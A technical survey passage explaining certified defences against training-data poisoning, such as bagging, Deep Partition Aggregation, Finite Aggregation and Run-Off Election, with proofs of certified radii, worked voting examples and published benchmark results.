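Jia and colleagues used a small convolutional network as the base model for MNIST and the 20-layer residual network ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. They certified all 10,000 test images of each dataset. Their default settings were 1,000 models, α = 0.001, and subsets of 30 training images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. By default, they also added altered copies of the images in each subset to the training data. They then varied one setting at a time.

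The 91.1% certified accuracy on MNIST at *r* = 100 came from 1,000 models, each trained on a subset of 100 examples. With the error allowance above, an image is certified at this radius only if the winning class gets at least 73.7% of the votes when they split between two classes. With exact shares, about 65% would be enough. The certified accuracy therefore leaves out images whose true margin is large enough but whose vote falls short. Estimating the shares also lowers the largest radius this ensemble can certify from 414 to 393.

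Certified accuracy rose with *M* and changed relatively little with α, as the calculations above suggest. Larger subsets gave higher accuracy without poisoning, but their certified accuracy fell faster as *r* increased.

On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues also tried transfer learning, in which a model reuses what another model learned from different data. They extracted features from the images with Inception-v3, a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and trained the base models on those features, using subsets of 100 examples. This increased the certified accuracy significantly, because a model that starts from useful features needs fewer examples. The gain depends on the assumption that nobody had poisoned Inception-v3.

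### The comparison on MNIST 1-versus-7

Jia and colleagues compared bagging with three earlier certified defences on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training and 2,163 test images. They chose a small task because the earlier methods train every model on the full training set. With 1,000 models, each pass through the data covers 13 million examples, compared with 50,000 for bagging with subsets of 50. At *r* = 50, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, and the earlier methods had 0%.

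Two of the competing methods were designed for a different threat. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to every pixel and label in the training data, and to the test image, and takes a vote over models trained on different noisy copies. Its certificate covers attacks that change up to a given number of individual pixels and labels. In its own experiment, with 100 training digits and 10,000 models, it certified 36% of the test images against two such changes. The label-flipping defence of Rosenfeld and colleagues covers attacks that change up to a given number of labels.

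To compare these two methods with bagging, Jia and colleagues extended them to noise on the pixels and labels of the training data. This made the two methods identical, so they reported one result for both. An attacker who replaces a whole training example can change 784 pixels and a label, so a certificate for *F* changed values covers only *F*/785 examples, rounded down. Covering 50 examples would require a certificate for 39,250 changed values.

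The converted method could not have certified robustness to changing even one training example. Jia and colleagues reduced the pixels to black and white and flipped each value with probability 0.3. If an attacker changes eight values, the noisy datasets in which at most two of the eight have their original value go from 1.1% of all noisy datasets to 55%. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models shows only that the losing class has a share below about 1.5%, so all of these datasets might vote for that class, and it could win after the attack. The largest possible certificate with these settings is therefore seven changed values, but covering one training example requires 785. The failure to certify any examples follows from the conversion and the number of models, and would have been the same for any dataset of this kind.

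The conversion is fair for comparing what each method guarantees when an attacker may rewrite whole examples, which is the question Jia and colleagues asked. It correctly translates a limit on changed values into a limit on changed examples. But the result doesn't measure how well the other methods work against the attacks they were designed for. Rosenfeld and colleagues, for example, certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flipped labels, using features learned without labels. The conversion also loses an advantage of their original method, which needs no sampling.

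The third rival, the differential privacy defence of Ma and colleagues, needed no such conversion, since it already counts inserted, deleted and modified examples. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because it bounds the expected accuracy over the test set and doesn't certify individual predictions. Jia and colleagues chose the privacy parameters ε = 0.3 and δ = 10^−5 to roughly match bagging's accuracy at *r* = 0. (The parameter δ is a small additional probability by which the learner may exceed the limit set by ε.) They also gave this method an advantage by using the average accuracy of 1,000 private models without subtracting anything for sampling error.

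With these parameters, each changed example divides the guaranteed accuracy by *e*^0.3, or about 1.35, and δ lowers it a little further. The guaranteed accuracy is below 5% after ten changes and reaches zero at about 35, so the formula again determined the result of the comparison at *r* = 50. Ma and colleagues themselves suspected that the formula understates the real protection.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) attributes the weakness of earlier privacy-based certificates to describing privacy too coarsely, with a single pair of ε and δ or a related summary. It instead uses the whole curve of possible pairs to derive tight certificates for individual predictions when the attacker adds or removes training examples. These certificates apply to DP-SGD, the private training method that Jia and colleagues used in their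 comparison, so the zero from 2020 does not show what privacy-based defences can certify today.

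## Disjoint subsets and certificates obtained by counting votes

The ideal ensemble has far too many subsets to train a model on each, so its vote shares must be estimated, which reduces the certified radius. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation uses a much smaller ensemble. It divides the training data into *M* disjoint subsets and trains one base model on each. These *M* models are the whole ensemble, so the defender can count their votes instead of estimating vote shares. As in the spam filter with three models, inserting or deleting one example changes one subset and therefore at most one vote.

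### Assigning examples to subsets

A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a piece of data into a whole number. The defender calculates the hash of each training example, divides it by the number of subsets, *M*, and uses the remainder as the number of the example's subset. For images, Levine and Feizi's hash is the sum of the pixel values. If an image's pixel values add up to 370,112 and there are 250 subsets, the image goes into subset 112.

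The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that an example's subset doesn't change with the other examples, their number or their order. Suppose the defender instead put the first 200 of 50,000 emails into the first subset, the next 200 into the second, and so on. An attacker who inserted one email at the top of the list would push the last email of each subset into the next, which would change all 250 subsets and could change all 250 votes.

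Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, state the requirement more generally. They separate data known to be clean from suspect data, which the attacker may have changed. The subset to which a suspect item is assigned may depend on that item and on any of the clean data, but not on other suspect items. They also allow schemes that copy an example into several subsets, as long as the certificate counts every subset that one change can affect.

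The hash can be public. An attacker who knows it can adjust a few pixels to place a poisoned image in any chosen subset, but the proof already assumes the attacker picks the most useful subsets. With random subsets, the defender has to keep the draw unpredictable until the data is fixed. The choice of hash affects accuracy, because a hash that spreads the examples unevenly leaves some models with very little data.

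### Deterministic training

The base learner must be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same model from the same subset. Otherwise a model's vote could change after retraining even if the attacker didn't alter its subset, and the proof requires such votes to stay fixed. Jia and colleagues don't need this condition because their vote shares are probabilities that include any randomness in training.

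Neural networks usually start from random weights, process the examples in random order and train on randomly cropped images. Levine and Feizi sort the images in each subset by pixel values and label, so that the order in which the data arrives has no effect. They also set each model's seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers, to the number of its subset. Using one seed for all the models would also make training deterministic, but it tends to make their mistakes more alike. In a label-flipping experiment on MNIST with 3,000 subsets, sharing a seed lowered the accuracy of the ensemble from 93.9% to 91.6%, even though the individual models were slightly more accurate.

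Preprocessing can also make the subsets depend on each other. The published training code that Levine and Feizi started from rescaled images with constants calculated from the entire training set. One poisoned image would have changed those constants and therefore the data of every base model, so Levine and Feizi calculated the constants separately for each subset.

Fixed seeds may still not be enough. *RepDL*, which presents a software library for reproducible training, reports that the usual settings can control the random numbers but not the small differences in floating-point arithmetic between runs and between computers. Such a difference could in principle change a vote without any attack, so strictly speaking the certificate requires software that gives identical results every time. The library achieves this by enforcing correct rounding and making results independent of the order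 of operations.

### The radius and its proof

Let *N*_w be the number of votes for the winning class and *N*_j the number for another class *j*. Levine and Feizi number the classes and settle ties in favour of the lower number. A class with a lower number than the winner can therefore take over with a tie, while a class with a higher number needs one more vote than the winner. To account for this, let *t*_j be 1 if class *j* has a lower number than the winner and 0 if it has a higher one. The certified radius is

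*r** = ⌊(*N*_w − max(*N*_j + *t*_j)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum is over all classes except the winner and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof has four steps:

1. Let *D′* be a dataset at a symmetric difference of *r* from *D*. An example that is in both datasets has the same hash in both, so it stays in the same subset. A subset can change only by gaining an inserted example or losing a deleted one, and each insertion or deletion concerns one subset. At most *r* subsets change.
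2. On every unchanged subset, the deterministic base learner produces the same model as before, which casts the same vote. At most *r* votes change.
3. The winner therefore keeps at least *N*_w − *r* votes, and any other class *j* has at most *N*_j + *r*.
4. The winner still wins if *N*_w − *r* ≥ *N*_j + *r* + *t*_j for every other class. This is the same as 2*r* ≤ *N*_w − (*N*_j + *t*_j), which is true for every *j* as long as *r* ≤ *r**.

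Suppose 250 base models are each trained on about 200 CIFAR-10 images. For one test image, 140 models vote "cat", 60 vote "dog", and the other 50 votes go to the remaining classes, none of which gets close to 60. The formula gives (140 − 60)/2 = 40. If 40 models switch from "cat" to "dog", the vote is tied 100–100, and "cat" wins because it has the lower class number (3, versus 5 for "dog", in the usual numbering). With one more switch, "dog" would win 101–99.

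If the votes are instead 140 for "dog" and 60 for "cat", the runner-up has the lower class number, so the formula gives (140 − 61)/2 = 39.5, and the radius is 39. After 39 switches "dog" leads by 101–99, but after 40 there is a tie, which "cat" wins. If the ensemble settled ties at random, the radius would be 39 in both cases. The radius is measured in symmetric difference, so modifying an image counts as one deletion and one insertion. A radius of 40 therefore covers 20 modified images, and a radius of 39 covers 19.

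The radius is largest when the vote is unanimous, so that *N*_w = *M* and every other class has zero votes. It is then *M*/2, rounded down, if the winner is the lowest-numbered class, and the tie-break can reduce it by one for any other winner. With 250 models, the radius is 125 for the lowest-numbered class and 124 for any other. An attacker who changes one example in half of the subsets may control half of the votes, and the vote count alone is not enough to rule this out. Raising the maximum radius requires dividing the data into more subsets, which leaves less data for each model.

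### Label flips and unlabelled data

In some applications an attacker can change labels but not inputs, for instance if the photographs come from a trusted archive and strangers on the internet label them. For this case Levine and Feizi propose a semi-supervised variant, in which each base model uses the labels in its own subset and all *n* training images without their labels. The base models can safely share the unlabelled images because the attacker cannot alter them. With 250 subsets of CIFAR-10, the extra data raised the average base model's test accuracy from 35% in the general method to 86%.

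Training every base model on all the images would take a lot of computation, so Levine and Feizi first train a single network to extract features from the unlabelled images. On MNIST they use RotNet, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. On CIFAR-10 they use SimCLR, which learns to recognise altered copies of the same image. Each base model then only has to learn to predict classes from these features. The feature extractor influences all *M* models, but flipping labels cannot change it because its training uses no labels.

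To form the subsets, the defender sorts all the images by their pixel values and assigns the first image to the first subset, the second to the second, and so on, returning to the first subset after every *M* images. This rule is safe here because the attacker cannot add, remove or alter images, so every image keeps its place in the order. It would be unsafe if the attacker could insert images, since an insertion shifts the positions of other images.

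Flipping an image's label leaves the image in the same subset, so each flip affects at most one vote. The formula for the radius is unchanged, except that *r* now counts label flips. In the example with 140 votes for "cat", the certificate covers 40 flips. Under the symmetric difference, where each flip counts as two changes, the certificate would cover only 20 flips.

The pixel-sum hash also ignores labels, so it would keep a relabelled image in its subset. A hash that included the label could move the image to another subset and change two votes. Sorting's advantage over the pixel-sum hash is that it makes the subsets equal in size. Removing ten training examples usually lowers a model's accuracy more than adding ten raises it, so Levine and Feizi expected equal subsets to give the best average accuracy. On MNIST with 1,200 subsets, sorting raised the average accuracy of the base models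 from 78.6% to 80.8%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was less than half a percentage point.

In the most extreme case of the method, Levine and Feizi trained 13,007 base models on one label each to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They first divided the unlabelled images into two clusters of similar images. Each model votes for its one label if the test image is in the same cluster as its labelled image, and for the other digit otherwise. The ensemble classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and each of these predictions was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all the labels. By the formula, this radius corresponds to a vote of 12,456 to 551. The result depends on the task being unusually easy, since the images alone almost separate the two digits and the labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which digit.

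Levine and Feizi call their certificates exact because they contain no estimation error. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses the word only for certificates that find the true largest number of label flips a prediction can withstand. Counting votes gives this number if at least *r** + 1 of the models that voted for the winner would switch to the runner-up after a single flip in each of their subsets. In the example, this means 41 of the 140 models that voted "cat". If fewer models would switch after a single flip, the ensemble may be more robust than its certificate shows.

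### How disjoint subsets compare with random ones

If the subsets are disjoint, *r* flipped labels can affect at most *r* of the *M* subsets, a share of *r*/*M* = *rs*/*n*. In Levine and Feizi's example of 200 flips among 60,000 labels, with 50 labels per base model, this share is at most 200/1,200 = 0.167, compared with 0.154 for random subsets. The required margin is twice the share, so it rises only from 0.308 with random subsets to 0.333 with disjoint ones.

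The shares are similar because 200 flips are few compared with 1,200 subsets. Some random subsets contain two or more flipped labels, which wastes some of the attacker's flips, while an attacker facing disjoint subsets can put every flip into a different one. These overlaps are rare when there are few flips but become more common as the attack grows, so the gap widens. At 600 flips, the affected share is about 0.395 with random subsets but one half with disjoint subsets, at which point even a unanimous vote can end in a tie. An ideal ensemble with random subsets reaches that point only at about 825 flips. In general, using disjoint subsets lowers the ceiling from about 0.69 *n*/*s* to 0.5 *n*/*s*.

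Disjoint subsets compare less favourably with random subsets when the attacker can rewrite whole examples, because each replacement can change two disjoint subsets. Two hundred replacements could therefore affect 400 of the 1,200 disjoint subsets, or a third, while the share of random subsets affected would still be about 0.154.

These losses have to be weighed against the loss from estimating the margin. The table below again uses the vote of 140 to 60, which gives "cat" 56% and "dog" 24%, with *n* = 50,000 and *s* = 200. The numbers for the sampled ensembles are based on the same observed shares and an error allowance of 0.001 for 10,000 test images in ten classes. The two numbers for disjoint subsets are for the two tie-break cases.

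| Ensemble | Insertions | Deletions | Modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets, ideal ensemble | 69 | 96 | 43 |
| Random subsets, 1,000 models | 34 | 40 | 19 |
| Random subsets, 250 models | abstains | abstains | abstains |
| Disjoint subsets, 250 models | 40 or 39 | 40 or 39 | 20 or 19 |

Random subsets would give much larger radii if the exact shares were known. When the shares have to be estimated, however, 1,000 random subsets certify no larger a radius than 250 disjoint subsets do, even though they take four times as much training. With only 250 random subsets, the defender could not certify this prediction. Those subsets would also leave out about 37% of the training images, whereas a partition uses every image exactly once.

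The certificate from disjoint subsets also applies to the ensemble the defender uses. If an attacker inserts 40 images and the defender retrains the 250 models, their vote will still be "cat". This guarantee has no failure probability, so it doesn't weaken as the number of test inputs grows. However, the defender must use a deterministic base learner and can no longer choose the number of models *M* and the subset size *s* separately, because *M* is about *n*/*s*.

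*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares published results on CIFAR-10. Disjoint subsets certified more than 46% of test images correctly against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. The figures for random subsets were below 40% and below 25%, with an error allowance of 0.1%. However, the experiments used different network architectures, and the two results for disjoint subsets come from separate ensembles, one of 50 models and one of 250.

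The attacks also differ slightly, because only the certificates for random subsets cover 10 modifications. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the threat models differ, but regard insertions as the most practical threat. Against 10 modified images, which make a symmetric difference of 20, disjoint subsets guarantee only 34%. Random subsets may do better in that case, but their figure is given only as below 40%.

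## Overlapping subsets and two-round votes

A defender could also count votes exactly with random subsets by drawing *M* subsets once and treating the *M* models trained on them as the whole ensemble. But some training examples would then end up in many subsets. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, show how much this helps an attacker and propose a different way of forming the subsets.

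### Random subsets in a fixed ensemble

Suppose a defender randomly draws 50 subsets of 1,000 images each from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and trains a model on each. Each image is in one subset on average, but about 160 images are in five or more, and about two dozen are in six or more. An attacker who knows the draw can choose five of these images that share few subsets and so change the training data of 26 of the 50 models. If the attacker controls every model whose data has changed, they can turn even a unanimous vote into a 26 to 24 win for their chosen class.

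The ideal ensemble in the proof by Jia and colleagues has no such weak points, because every image is in the same share of the possible subsets. For any five images, about 9.5% of the subsets contain at least one of them. The damage therefore depends only on how many images the attacker changes. In a fixed ensemble, it also depends on which images the attacker changes, and the certificate has to hold even if the attacker chooses them after seeing which subsets were drawn.

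Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound on the budget that a fixed ensemble can tolerate. Let *S*ᵢ be the set of base models trained on example *i*. The bound is the size of the smallest group of examples that together reach more than half of the models:

*r̄* = min |Π| such that |⋃ *S*ᵢ over *i* in Π| > *M*/2.

An attacker with this budget leaves the original winner with fewer than *M*/2 votes and gives another class more than *M*/2. No prediction can then have a certificate that relies only on the subsets and the votes, however large its margin. Finding *r̄* exactly is an NP-hard covering problem, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. There is a simple way to guarantee a high value, though. If no example is in more than Γ subsets, then *r* examples reach at most *r*Γ models, so the attacker needs more than *M*/(2Γ) examples. (The paper prints *n* in place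 of *M* here, but the argument gives *M*.)

### Hash bagging

Chen and colleagues propose hash bagging, which limits the number of subsets that can contain any one training example. The defender chooses the subset size *s*, and a hash function then divides the training data into about *n*/*s* disjoint subsets, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. If the defender wants more models than that, a second hash function divides the same data differently, and so on until there are *M* subsets. For example, with six training examples and three subsets of three, one hash function produces two subsets and another produces the third.

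An insertion or deletion changes at most one subset per hash function, and a modification changes at most two. With *h* hash functions, *r* insertions or deletions can change at most *hr* votes, so the prediction cannot change if the winner leads by more than 2*hr* votes. The defender can choose *M* and *s* separately, which a single partition does not allow. Training still has to be deterministic.

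Chen and colleagues tested ensembles of 50 models on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The table gives the number of certified predictions out of 10,000, with each test input certified separately. (Their certificate for a whole test set gives higher numbers.)

| Budget as a share of *M* | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hashed | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, hashed |
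|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,737 | 8,221 | 7,432 | 9,576 |
| 10% | 0 | 7,268 | 0 | 9,307 |
| 15% | 0 | 6,067 | 0 | 8,932 |
| 20% | 0 | 5,320 | 0 | 8,671 |
| 25% | 0 | 4,229 | 0 | 8,238 |

A budget of 10% is five changes, which can reach 26 models in the CIFAR-10 example above, so the bound predicts the zero for random subsets. The counts of certified predictions include wrong predictions that an attacker cannot change. With hashed subsets, 6,305 of the 8,221 certified predictions were correct, compared with 2,621 of 2,737 with random subsets.

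A modified image counts as one change for the random subsets but as two for the hashed ones. For five modified images, the comparison is therefore between zero for the random subsets and 5,320 for the hashed ones, which is the hashed figure at 20%. Hashing still has a large advantage.

This is not an advantage over Deep Partition Aggregation, however, because *s* was *n*/*M* in these experiments, so one hash function was enough and the hashed subsets were disjoint. The table shows how much random overlaps weaken a fixed ensemble.

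Chen and colleagues also tested hashed subsets that overlap. On a dataset about a bank's telephone marketing, they trained each model on 5% of the data. With 20 models the subsets were disjoint, and 9,599 of 10,000 predictions had a certificate at the smallest budget tested. With 40 models, from two hash functions, 9,638 did. The results are nearly the same because an inserted example affects one vote in 20 or two votes in 40, which is 5% either way. On Fashion-MNIST, with the subset size fixed, certified robustness peaked when the subsets together contained every training example once, and declined slightly when more models made them overlap. Hash bagging therefore lets the defender choose the ensemble more freely, but its overlaps do not increase the certificate.

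### Finite Aggregation

Wang and colleagues found a way to get a larger certificate from overlapping subsets. Their method, Finite Aggregation, has three steps:

1. Split the training data into *M* disjoint pieces with a hash function.
2. Copy each piece into *d* of the *M* subsets. A random number generator with a fixed seed picks *d* different offsets once, and piece *i* goes into the subsets whose numbers are *i* plus each offset, starting again from the beginning after the last subset. Every subset then consists of exactly *d* pieces.
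3. Train one deterministic base model on each subset and take a majority vote.

With *d* = 1, this is Deep Partition Aggregation. For larger *d*, the natural comparison is with a disjoint ensemble of *M*/*d* models, because each of its models trains on the same amount of data. For example, CIFAR-10 could be split into 50 disjoint subsets of 1,000 images or into 1,600 pieces of about 31 images. With *d* = 32, each of the 1,600 overlapping subsets contains 32 pieces, or about 1,000 images. An inserted image changes one piece and so at most 32 of the 1,600 votes. This is 2% of the votes, the same share as one vote in the disjoint ensemble of 50.

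The extra robustness comes from accounting for how those 32 models vote. With disjoint subsets, the certificate must be computed as if each inserted image affects a model that votes for the winner, because the attacker can usually find enough such models. The 32 models that share a piece rarely all vote for the winner, and the attacker cannot affect only the ones that do.

To calculate the certificate, the defender considers one rival class at a time and works out how much damage each piece could do. The worst case is that every model trained on the piece switches to the rival. A model that voted for the winner then reduces the winner's lead by two votes. One that voted for a third class reduces it by one, and one that already voted for the rival does no damage. The total damage of piece *i* is

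δᵢ = *d* + (votes for the winner) − (votes for the rival),

where the votes are those of the *d* models trained on the piece. Since *r* insertions and deletions change at most *r* pieces, they cannot reduce the lead by more than the sum of the *r* largest δᵢ. The prediction is safe if, for every rival *j*,

sum of the *r* largest δᵢ ≤ *N*_w − *N*_j − *t*_j,

where *t*_j is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, as before. If two of these pieces share a model, the sum counts the damage to that model twice. This can make the radius smaller than necessary, but never too large.

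### A vote with twelve models

Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a small example. Six models trained on disjoint subsets cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". If one "cat" vote moves to "bird", the two classes tie 2–2. "Bird" wins the tie because it has the lower class number, so the certified radius is zero.

In an example with twelve models and *d* = 2, each piece goes to two neighbouring models, and the last model is next to the first. The vote shares are the same as before, with six votes for "cat" and two for each of the other classes. If every second model votes "cat", each piece affects exactly one "cat" model. An attacker who wants "bird" to win does the most damage by targeting a piece shared by a "cat" model and a "dog" or "deer" model, for which δ is 3. After this attack "cat" still wins 5–4, so the certificate covers one insertion or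 deletion.

If the six "cat" models were all adjacent instead, the attacker could choose a piece shared by two of them. Its damage would be 4, the vote would tie at 4–4, and "bird" would win. The radius would be zero, as with disjoint subsets.

The radius is at least as large as that of disjoint subsets with the same vote shares. Each piece affects only *d* models, and each model can reduce the lead by at most two votes, so one piece can reduce it by at most 2*d*. The most that *r* changes can reduce the lead is therefore 2*dr* votes out of *M*, which is the same share as the 2*r* votes out of *M*/*d* used in the certificate for disjoint subsets.

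The same quantities also limit the possible gain. Adding up δᵢ over all the pieces counts each model *d* times, so the average damage is exactly *d*(1 + *v*), where *v* is the vote margin as a share of all votes. The *r* largest values cannot add up to less than *r* times the average. Apart from rounding and ties, the certified radius is therefore at most

(*M*/*d*) × *v*/(1 + *v*),

compared with (*M*/*d*) × *v*/2 for disjoint subsets. For the earlier example of 250 disjoint models, with 140 votes for "cat" and 60 for "dog", the margin is 0.32. Finite Aggregation with the same vote shares could raise the radius from 40 to 60 at most. When the vote is close, the limit is almost double the radius for disjoint subsets, and when the vote is unanimous there is no gain.

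As *d* grows, Finite Aggregation approaches an ideal ensemble in which each example enters each subset independently with probability *d*/*M*. Wang and colleagues use this to connect methods based on random subsets with those based on fixed ones. The ideal ensemble of Jia and colleagues could certify 69 insertions for the vote above. Finite Aggregation certifies fewer, partly because it counts damage twice where pieces share a model, but its certificate is exact and does not depend on estimated shares.

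### Gains and training cost

Wang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. These are the largest gains in certified accuracy they report for four ensembles:

| Dataset | Disjoint models | *d* | Models in Finite Aggregation | *r* | Disjoint subsets | Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 32 | 38,400 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% |
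| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 32 | 1,600 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 16 | 4,000 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 32 | 3,200 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% |

Accuracy without an attack changed by less than a third of a percentage point in each case. Training takes *d* times as long because there are *d* times as many models, each trained on as much data as in the disjoint ensemble. The gain of 3.05 points on MNIST therefore requires 32 times the training.

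The gains are smaller at the largest radii. With 1,600 models on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at *r* = 20 rose only from 19.36% to 19.93%. A radius of 20 requires a nearly unanimous vote with 50 disjoint models, and the limit above leaves little room for improvement there. GTSRB with 50 disjoint models is an exception, with certified accuracy at *r* = 24 rising from 14.27% to 17.61%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ties. When ties are broken against the winning class, its margin shrinks by one vote, which is one in 50 in the disjoint ensemble but only one in 1,600 in the larger one.

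In a few settings with small *d*, the certified accuracy fell slightly, for example from 25.81% to 25.51% on CIFAR-10 with 250 disjoint models, *d* = 3 and *r* = 30. This does not contradict the proof, because the proof compares the two certificates for the same vote shares, and separately trained ensembles do not vote identically. When Wang and colleagues applied both certificates to the same 38,400 MNIST models, 58% of the test images got a larger radius, by 17.9 changes on average. For the 1,600 CIFAR-10 models, the figures were 38% and 1.2 changes.

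### Run-Off Election

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same subsets but changes how the models vote. In a single vote, a model that prefers a third class adds nothing to the winner's lead over the runner-up. When the base models are weak, as with 250 disjoint subsets of CIFAR-10, many votes go to classes that have no chance of winning, which wastes a lot of information.

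A neural network classifier calculates a score for every class (the scores are called logits) and votes for the class with the highest one. The scores therefore also show which of any two classes the model prefers. Run-Off Election uses them in two rounds:

1. Each model votes for its favourite class. The two classes with the most votes go through to the second round.
2. Every model, including those that favoured an eliminated class, votes for whichever of the two finalists has the higher score. The class with more votes is the prediction.

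The second round needs no additional training, but it gives the attacker more ways to change the result, and the certificate has to cover all of them. The runner-up may win the second round. Two other classes may overtake the predicted class in the first round and eliminate it. Or a third class may overtake the runner-up in the first round and then beat the predicted class in the second. To do this, the attacker may first take votes away from the runner-up, which would be pointless in a single-round vote.

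Take the 250 disjoint models again and suppose that "cat" gets 140 votes in the first round, "dog" 60, "deer" 30 and "bird" 20. Of the 50 models that voted "deer" or "bird", 30 prefer "cat" to "dog" and 20 prefer "dog". The second round is then 170–80. Suppose also that "cat" would beat "deer" by 180–70 if those two were the finalists, and that "bird" is further behind. The number of models the attacker has to control for each way of winning is:

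| How "cat" loses | What the attacker needs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" wins the second round | Remove a lead of 90; "cat" wins a tie | 46 |
| "Cat" drops out in the first round | "Dog" and "deer" both overtake "cat" | 64 |
| "Deer" replaces "dog" and beats "cat" | 15 models for the first round, 56 for the second | at least 56 |

The smallest number is 46, so the certified radius is 45 insertions or deletions. A single vote would give a radius of 40. The improvement comes entirely from the 50 models whose favourite was eliminated, because more of them preferred "cat" to "dog" than the reverse.

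The first and third rows use what Rezaei and colleagues call 1v1 certificates, which bound the number of changes needed for one class to beat another. For the third row, "deer" has to beat "dog" in one round and "cat" in the other. One changed model can help with both, so adding 15 and 56 would be unsafe. The certificate can use only the larger number.

The second row requires a 2v1 certificate, which applies when two classes must both overtake a third. "Cat" leads "dog" by 80 votes and "deer" by 110. Moving a model from "cat" to "dog" reduces the lead over "dog" by two and the lead over "deer" by one, and moving it to "deer" does the reverse. Each move therefore removes at most three votes from a combined lead of 190, so the attacker needs at least 64 moves. Sixty-four are enough, because 17 moves to "dog" and 47 to "deer" leave "cat" with 76 votes and each of the others with 77. For disjoint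 subsets, Rezaei and colleagues find the best way to divide the moves with dynamic programming, solving the problem for small leads first and working up to the actual ones.

Run-Off Election also works with the subsets of Finite Aggregation. The 1v1 certificates then use the damage each piece can do, much as before. The 2v1 certificate is harder to calculate because each piece affects a fixed group of models, and a piece that greatly reduces one lead may barely reduce the other. Rezaei and colleagues therefore bound the attack using weighted combinations of the two conditions instead of searching every possible set of pieces.

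A second round does not always help. If 40 of the 50 undecided models preferred "dog", the final vote would be 150–100 and the radius at most 25, below the 40 from a single vote. The two methods can also disagree about the winner. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that scores for classes other than a model's favourite may be less reliable, and that accuracy without an attack may fall slightly. They argue that the scores are still useful because choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among all of them. They found clear gains at larger budgets.

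### What the second round adds

The run-off round raised certified accuracy by up to about 3 to 4 percentage points over a single majority vote on the same kind of subsets. When it was combined with Finite Aggregation, the largest gains were 4.79 points on MNIST, 4.73 on CIFAR-10 and 3.54 on GTSRB. In some cases, a run-off among models trained on disjoint subsets did better than Finite Aggregation with a single vote while using about one thirty-second of the training computation. Adding a run-off is therefore a better first step than training more models for a defender with limited computing power.

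The abstract of *Run-Off Election* also mentions gains of 12 to 27 points over the previous best method, Finite Aggregation. These come from combining the second round with a boosted version of Deep Partition Aggregation, which an anonymous reviewer suggested. The boosted version uses extra training to improve each base model but keeps the data divided into disjoint subsets. One general way to do this is to train several networks on the same subset and average their scores. A poisoned example can still affect only one vote, because those networks together form one base model.

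The second round cannot account for most of the 12 to 27 points. When Rezaei and colleagues added it to the boosted ensemble, the largest gains were 3.49 points on MNIST, 3.70 on CIFAR-10 and 3.44 on GTSRB. The rest has to come from the better base models. A defender with additional training to spend may therefore gain more by improving the models on a fixed partition than by training many more models on overlapping subsets, as Finite Aggregation does.

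### Voting rules in later work

Later researchers have improved the certificates and the base models more than the voting rule. In a student project at Imperial College London, Ooi developed a general method for certifying several test inputs together, which can handle both Finite Aggregation and run-offs. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* tightens the certificate but keeps the majority vote. In their November 2026 work on graphs, Gosch and colleagues also keep the majority vote and improve the information that each model receives. In Ghitu and Wicker's attack tests on language models, the ensemble chooses each successive piece of text by an ordinary majority vote.

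Researchers also still use the simple method as a baseline. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* compares its certificates with those of Deep Partition Aggregation, using 100 disjoint subsets for CIFAR-10 and between 100 and 200 for MNIST. This baseline is weaker than the best voting defences, because a second round of voting could raise the certified accuracy of the same ensembles without further training.

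## How subset size trades accuracy against certified robustness

With disjoint subsets, the certified radius is about half the number of models times the vote margin. There are *n*/*s* models, so

*r* ≈ (*n*/*s*) × *v*/2,

where *v* is the margin as a share of all votes. Smaller subsets increase *n*/*s* but usually lower *v*, because each model has less data to learn from. Halving the subset size raises the radius only if the margin falls by less than half.

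### Insertions and deletions

Levine and Feizi trained ensembles of different sizes on CIFAR-10, MNIST and the traffic sign dataset GTSRB. The median radius in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%. The last column gives the vote margin that this radius requires.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of a base model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median radius | Margin at that radius |
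|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 34% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 80% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 8% |

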